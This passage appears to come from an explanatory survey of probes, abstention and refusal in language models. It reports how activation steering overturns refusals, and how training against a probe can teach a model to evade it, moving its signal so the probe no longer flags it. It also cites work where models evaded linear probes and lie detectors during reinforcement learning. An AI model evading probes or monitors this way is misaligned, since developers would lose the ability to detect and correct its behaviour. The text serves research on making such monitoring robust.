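Steering overturned refusals more often without the original reasoning, so that reasoning partly protected them. Reasoning from the steered run also reversed many refusals on its own. Both the activations and the written text therefore affect whether this model declines, and a refusal rate measured with reasoning off may not hold with it on. These results come from one small model, and the experiments didn't test which parts of the reasoning made the difference.

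A bound also depends on how accurately refusals are labelled. On 50 responses labelled by hand, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" found only 36% of the refusals, while a safety model found 84%.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reasoning models that estimates at every token how likely the final answer is to be correct, and stops when the estimate falls below the value of abstaining. If abstaining is worth 0.3 points and a correct answer 1, the model continues at an estimate of 0.5 and stops at 0.2. The paper proves that this rule scores at least as high on average as never abstaining. The rule can still score lower than one that checks only once, later in the response, if it stops a response that would have recovered from a low estimate.

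The proofs assume that the estimates are exact. In practice, a small probe estimates them from the activations, so the theorem justifies the rule but doesn't guarantee any error rate. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, Phi-3 alone was right 16% of the time. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, against 34% for the other methods. Qwen2.5 rose from 43% to 91%, against 75% for the best alternative. Per 100 problems, the system with Phi-3 gave about 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and withheld about 10 answers that would have been right.

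### When training targets the probe

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. This may happen to a probe's score if developers train a model to improve it. Suppose a model's activation for a question it can't answer is (3, 1), and a probe flags any question whose activation has a first number above 2. Training that penalises the flag could teach the model to produce (1, 3) instead, while later layers learn to use the second number. The model would behave as before, but the probe would no longer flag the question.

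A new probe trained on the changed model could still find the signal in the second number. Developers can also keep some probes out of training and check whether they remain accurate. If only the probe used in training gets worse, the model has probably learned to evade that probe. If the held-out probes also get worse but newly trained ones work, the signal has moved. If the new ones fail too, the signal may be gone or may have taken a form that this type of probe can't detect.

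Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, ran all three checks on Gemma-3-1B. They generated five responses to each toxic comment, and a linear probe picked the least and most toxic as a preference pair for DPO. For comparison, they also chose pairs with an ordinary classifier that reads the text. The model started with 23% toxic responses. The last three columns show how well probes could detect toxicity after training (AUROC):

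| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes still worked after the model was trained on the probe's choices, and they worked better than after training on the text classifier's choices, which involved no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer the responses a probe selects encourages it to keep the features the probe reads. That is possible, but DPO uses only the text of the two responses, so it isn't obvious why it would protect the activations. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts and a single training run, and the 11 to 15 toxic responses are weak evidence for comparing detectors.

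They also tried a more direct method, adding the probe's toxicity score to the loss during supervised fine-tuning, so that training could lower the score by changing the activations themselves. The probes used in training scored 0.974 without the penalty and between 0.942 and 0.958 with it, a small sign of evasion. New probes scored 0.957 to 0.973, about the same as without the penalty. The penalty also reduced toxic responses only slightly, from 38% to 35%.

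Other work gives more reason for concern. Wehner and Fritz cite experiments by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning, though probes that used attention or the strongest signal in a response were harder to evade. They also cite Cundy and Gleave, who found that training with a lie detector could make models either honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the set-up. The outcome seems to depend on how much pressure the training puts on the probe and by what route.

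GeoDe uses its probe only before fine-tuning begins, so training puts little pressure on the model to fool it, but the model can still learn the probe's mistakes. RLFR runs its probes on a frozen copy of the model, which prevents the model being trained from raising its reward by changing its own activations, but it could still learn to write text that the probes overrate. With either method, a developer needs to check the answers independently, even if the probes are accurate after training. Nobody has reported held-out and retrained probe scores for a model trained this way to say "I don't know".

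### Declining is not forgetting

Abstention training changes a model's output but doesn't erase the knowledge behind an answer it withholds. The reasoning-model experiment is consistent with this, since changing the activations, with no new training, brought back responses to requests that the model had always refused. The experiment measured whether the model complied, not whether the information was correct. Someone with access to a model's weights can remove its abstention, and a bound measured on the original model guarantees nothing about a modified copy.

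Fine-tuning can also destroy knowledge by accident, so a trained model's "I don't know" doesn't alone show whether the model never knew the answer, has lost it, or still has it. An operator who needs a model not to have private or dangerous information should keep that information out of the training data and the prompt, which is stronger protection than a low disclosure rate in tests.
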